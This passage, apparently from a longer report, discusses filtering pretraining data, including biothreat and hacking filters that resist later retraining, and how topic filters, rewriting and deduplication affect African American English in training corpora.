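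Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, and earlier safeguards often failed within a few hundred training steps. The more important result is that the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. But they could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so a model that can search the web may regain much of what the filter removed.

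In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the filter lowered the score by 2.9 percentage points, a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point advantage over chance. The post doesn't establish that Anthropic's released models use the filter.

Moonshot's case is the least clear evidence about pretraining. The company removed the material from both its training corpus and the environments in which the model practised tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). But K3.1 Pro is the older Kimi K3 with further training, as Franzen (2026) explains in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, so the cuts may have affected mainly that later training. The released model also solved far more of the hacking tasks than K3, which solved 33.3%.

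Moonshot said it didn't want its open release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a more modest aim than making the model harmless. It reported that a rival open model from DeepSeek had scored 85.7% on the same test. The uncut version of K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score, but the released version scored below it.

### Why a topic filter should remove less dialect

Toxicity classifiers rely on signs of rudeness, which vary between dialects. For example, "his ass" can be an insult or a pronoun, depending on who is writing. Filters for biological threats instead rely on terms such as "pathogen", which mean the same in African American English as in mainstream English and have no common dialect alternative. Annotators can also recognise a method for growing a virus without judging the writer's tone.

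Genre also works in the dialect's favour here. A group's removal rate is

removal rate = Σ (share of the group's pages on a topic × share of that topic's pages removed)

added up over all topics. Suppose that 10% of mainstream pages and 1% of dialect pages are about the life sciences, and a filter removes 80% of those pages and nothing else. It removes 8% of the mainstream pages and 0.8% of the dialect pages, so the retention ratio is 0.992 / 0.92, or about 1.08. The dialect's share of the corpus would go up slightly.

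Chen and colleagues' results fit this account. When they made their filter too aggressive, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the one they wanted to remove. If a topic filter's errors fall mostly on neighbouring topics, it is unlikely to remove a post about a cookout.

Like C4's filter, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter was a word list, and it removed a slightly larger share of documents than Shutterstock's list did (8.42% against about 7%). Its choice of words and its requirement of two matches should make it safer for dialect.

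The argument wouldn't hold for every topic. Hip hop lyrics mention guns and drugs far more often than pathogens, so a filter for firearms or drug dealing could remove a lot of them. A filter for hacking might wrongly flag slang if it relied on words such as "crack". A classifier trained only on formal writing could also behave unpredictably on text in a dialect, whatever the subject.

These experiments didn't measure how filtering affects dialect. Chen and colleagues tested prose, code, maths and general knowledge, but no dialect. O'Brien and colleagues checked for side effects with standard benchmarks in mainstream English. Their corpus also came from DCLM, where Deas and colleagues found only about one page in 9,000 labelled as African American English, so little dialect remained for the filter to remove. But O'Brien and colleagues have published their data and models. Researchers could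 compare removal rates for dialect and mainstream pages, ask speakers to check the labels, and then give the filtered and unfiltered models the same questions in both varieties.

A more precise filter would reduce the risk further. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This removed the target knowledge more effectively than deleting documents did, and better preserved related abilities. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, it multiplied the computing power needed to learn medicine by 7,000. The same approach could remove a slur and keep the rest of the page, though a biased classifier would still remove the wrong tokens from dialect text.

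The case for removing text before training is stronger for information about bioweapons than for rude language. Later training can stop a chatbot from being rude, and someone who undoes that training gains little that they couldn't write themselves. Someone who undoes a safeguard against bioweapons could gain a great deal. Filters for bioweapons information probably also remove the least dialect text.

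### Rewriting pages

Some developers have a language model rewrite a low-scoring page instead of deleting it, as in Nemotron-CC. A rewrite can remove clutter and errors while keeping most of the facts. It also raises the page's score, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found when they rewrote pages in the style of Wikipedia.

Rewriting text could be nearly as bad for dialect as deleting it. Suppose the Memphis blogger writes "my uncle be smoking brisket on Sundays". A good rewrite, "My uncle usually smokes brisket on Sundays", would keep the meaning but lose the dialect. A poor one, "My uncle is smoking brisket on Sunday", would also lose the sense that he does this regularly. Either way, the corpus loses an example of habitual "be".

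Retention ratios would not measure this loss. If a pipeline rewrote every dialect page and deleted none, the ratio would be 1 even though the corpus contained no dialect. Researchers auditing such a corpus would have to count dialect features in the text before and after rewriting.

The simplest remedy is to keep the original page next to its rewrite. The pair might be more useful than the original alone, because it would show the model two ways of saying the same thing. This would help only if the rewrites were accurate. If the model doing the rewriting misread the dialect, the model trained on the pairs would learn its mistakes.

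### Reasons for caution about adding dialect

Keeping more dialect text doesn't necessarily improve a dataset. Speakers of African American English judged much of the C4 text that a classifier had labeled as their dialect to be stereotyped or imitated, so a developer who kept more pages with that label would also keep more stereotyped and imitated text.

Deas and colleagues also argue that if developers collect text without involving the people who wrote it, greater representation could increase privacy risks and spread a distorted picture of the dialect. The lack of consent is a stronger objection when developers seek out dialect on purpose, because the most natural examples are in casual posts that people wrote for friends. It doesn't justify filtering dialect more strictly than other text, since Common Crawl doesn't ask mainstream writers for permission either.

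The easiest way to increase a rare dialect's share of the training data would be to copy each dialect page several times, as the Olmo pipeline does with its top-scoring pages. This would make the privacy problem worse, because models are more likely to memorise repeated text and then reproduce a particular person's words, perhaps including names and places.

Another objection to keeping African American English in training data is that its speakers may not want a chatbot to use it. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues, which found that African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. This is good evidence against making a chatbot use the dialect by default, but poor evidence for removing the dialect from a corpus, because people who prefer answers in mainstream English may still want the chatbot to understand questions in African American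 English. Deas and colleagues also distinguish understanding the dialect from generating it.

Developers can probably separate a model's ability to understand dialect from its tendency to write in it, since the models in *DiaLLM* seldom wrote in dialect until further training taught them to. The pretraining corpus mainly determines what a model can understand, and later training strongly influences how it writes.

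Deas and colleagues recommend that developers involve dialect speakers in choosing the text and take particular care with models for medicine and law, where these speakers already face unequal treatment. Developers could also pay speakers to write new text. *DiaLLM* used about 20 million tokens, or roughly 15 million words. At 1,000 words an hour, eight people working full time could write that much in about a year. They could agree to the use of their work, leave out private details and choose their own subjects. A large company could easily afford this, although *DiaLLM*'s mixed results suggest that 20 million tokens might not be enough.
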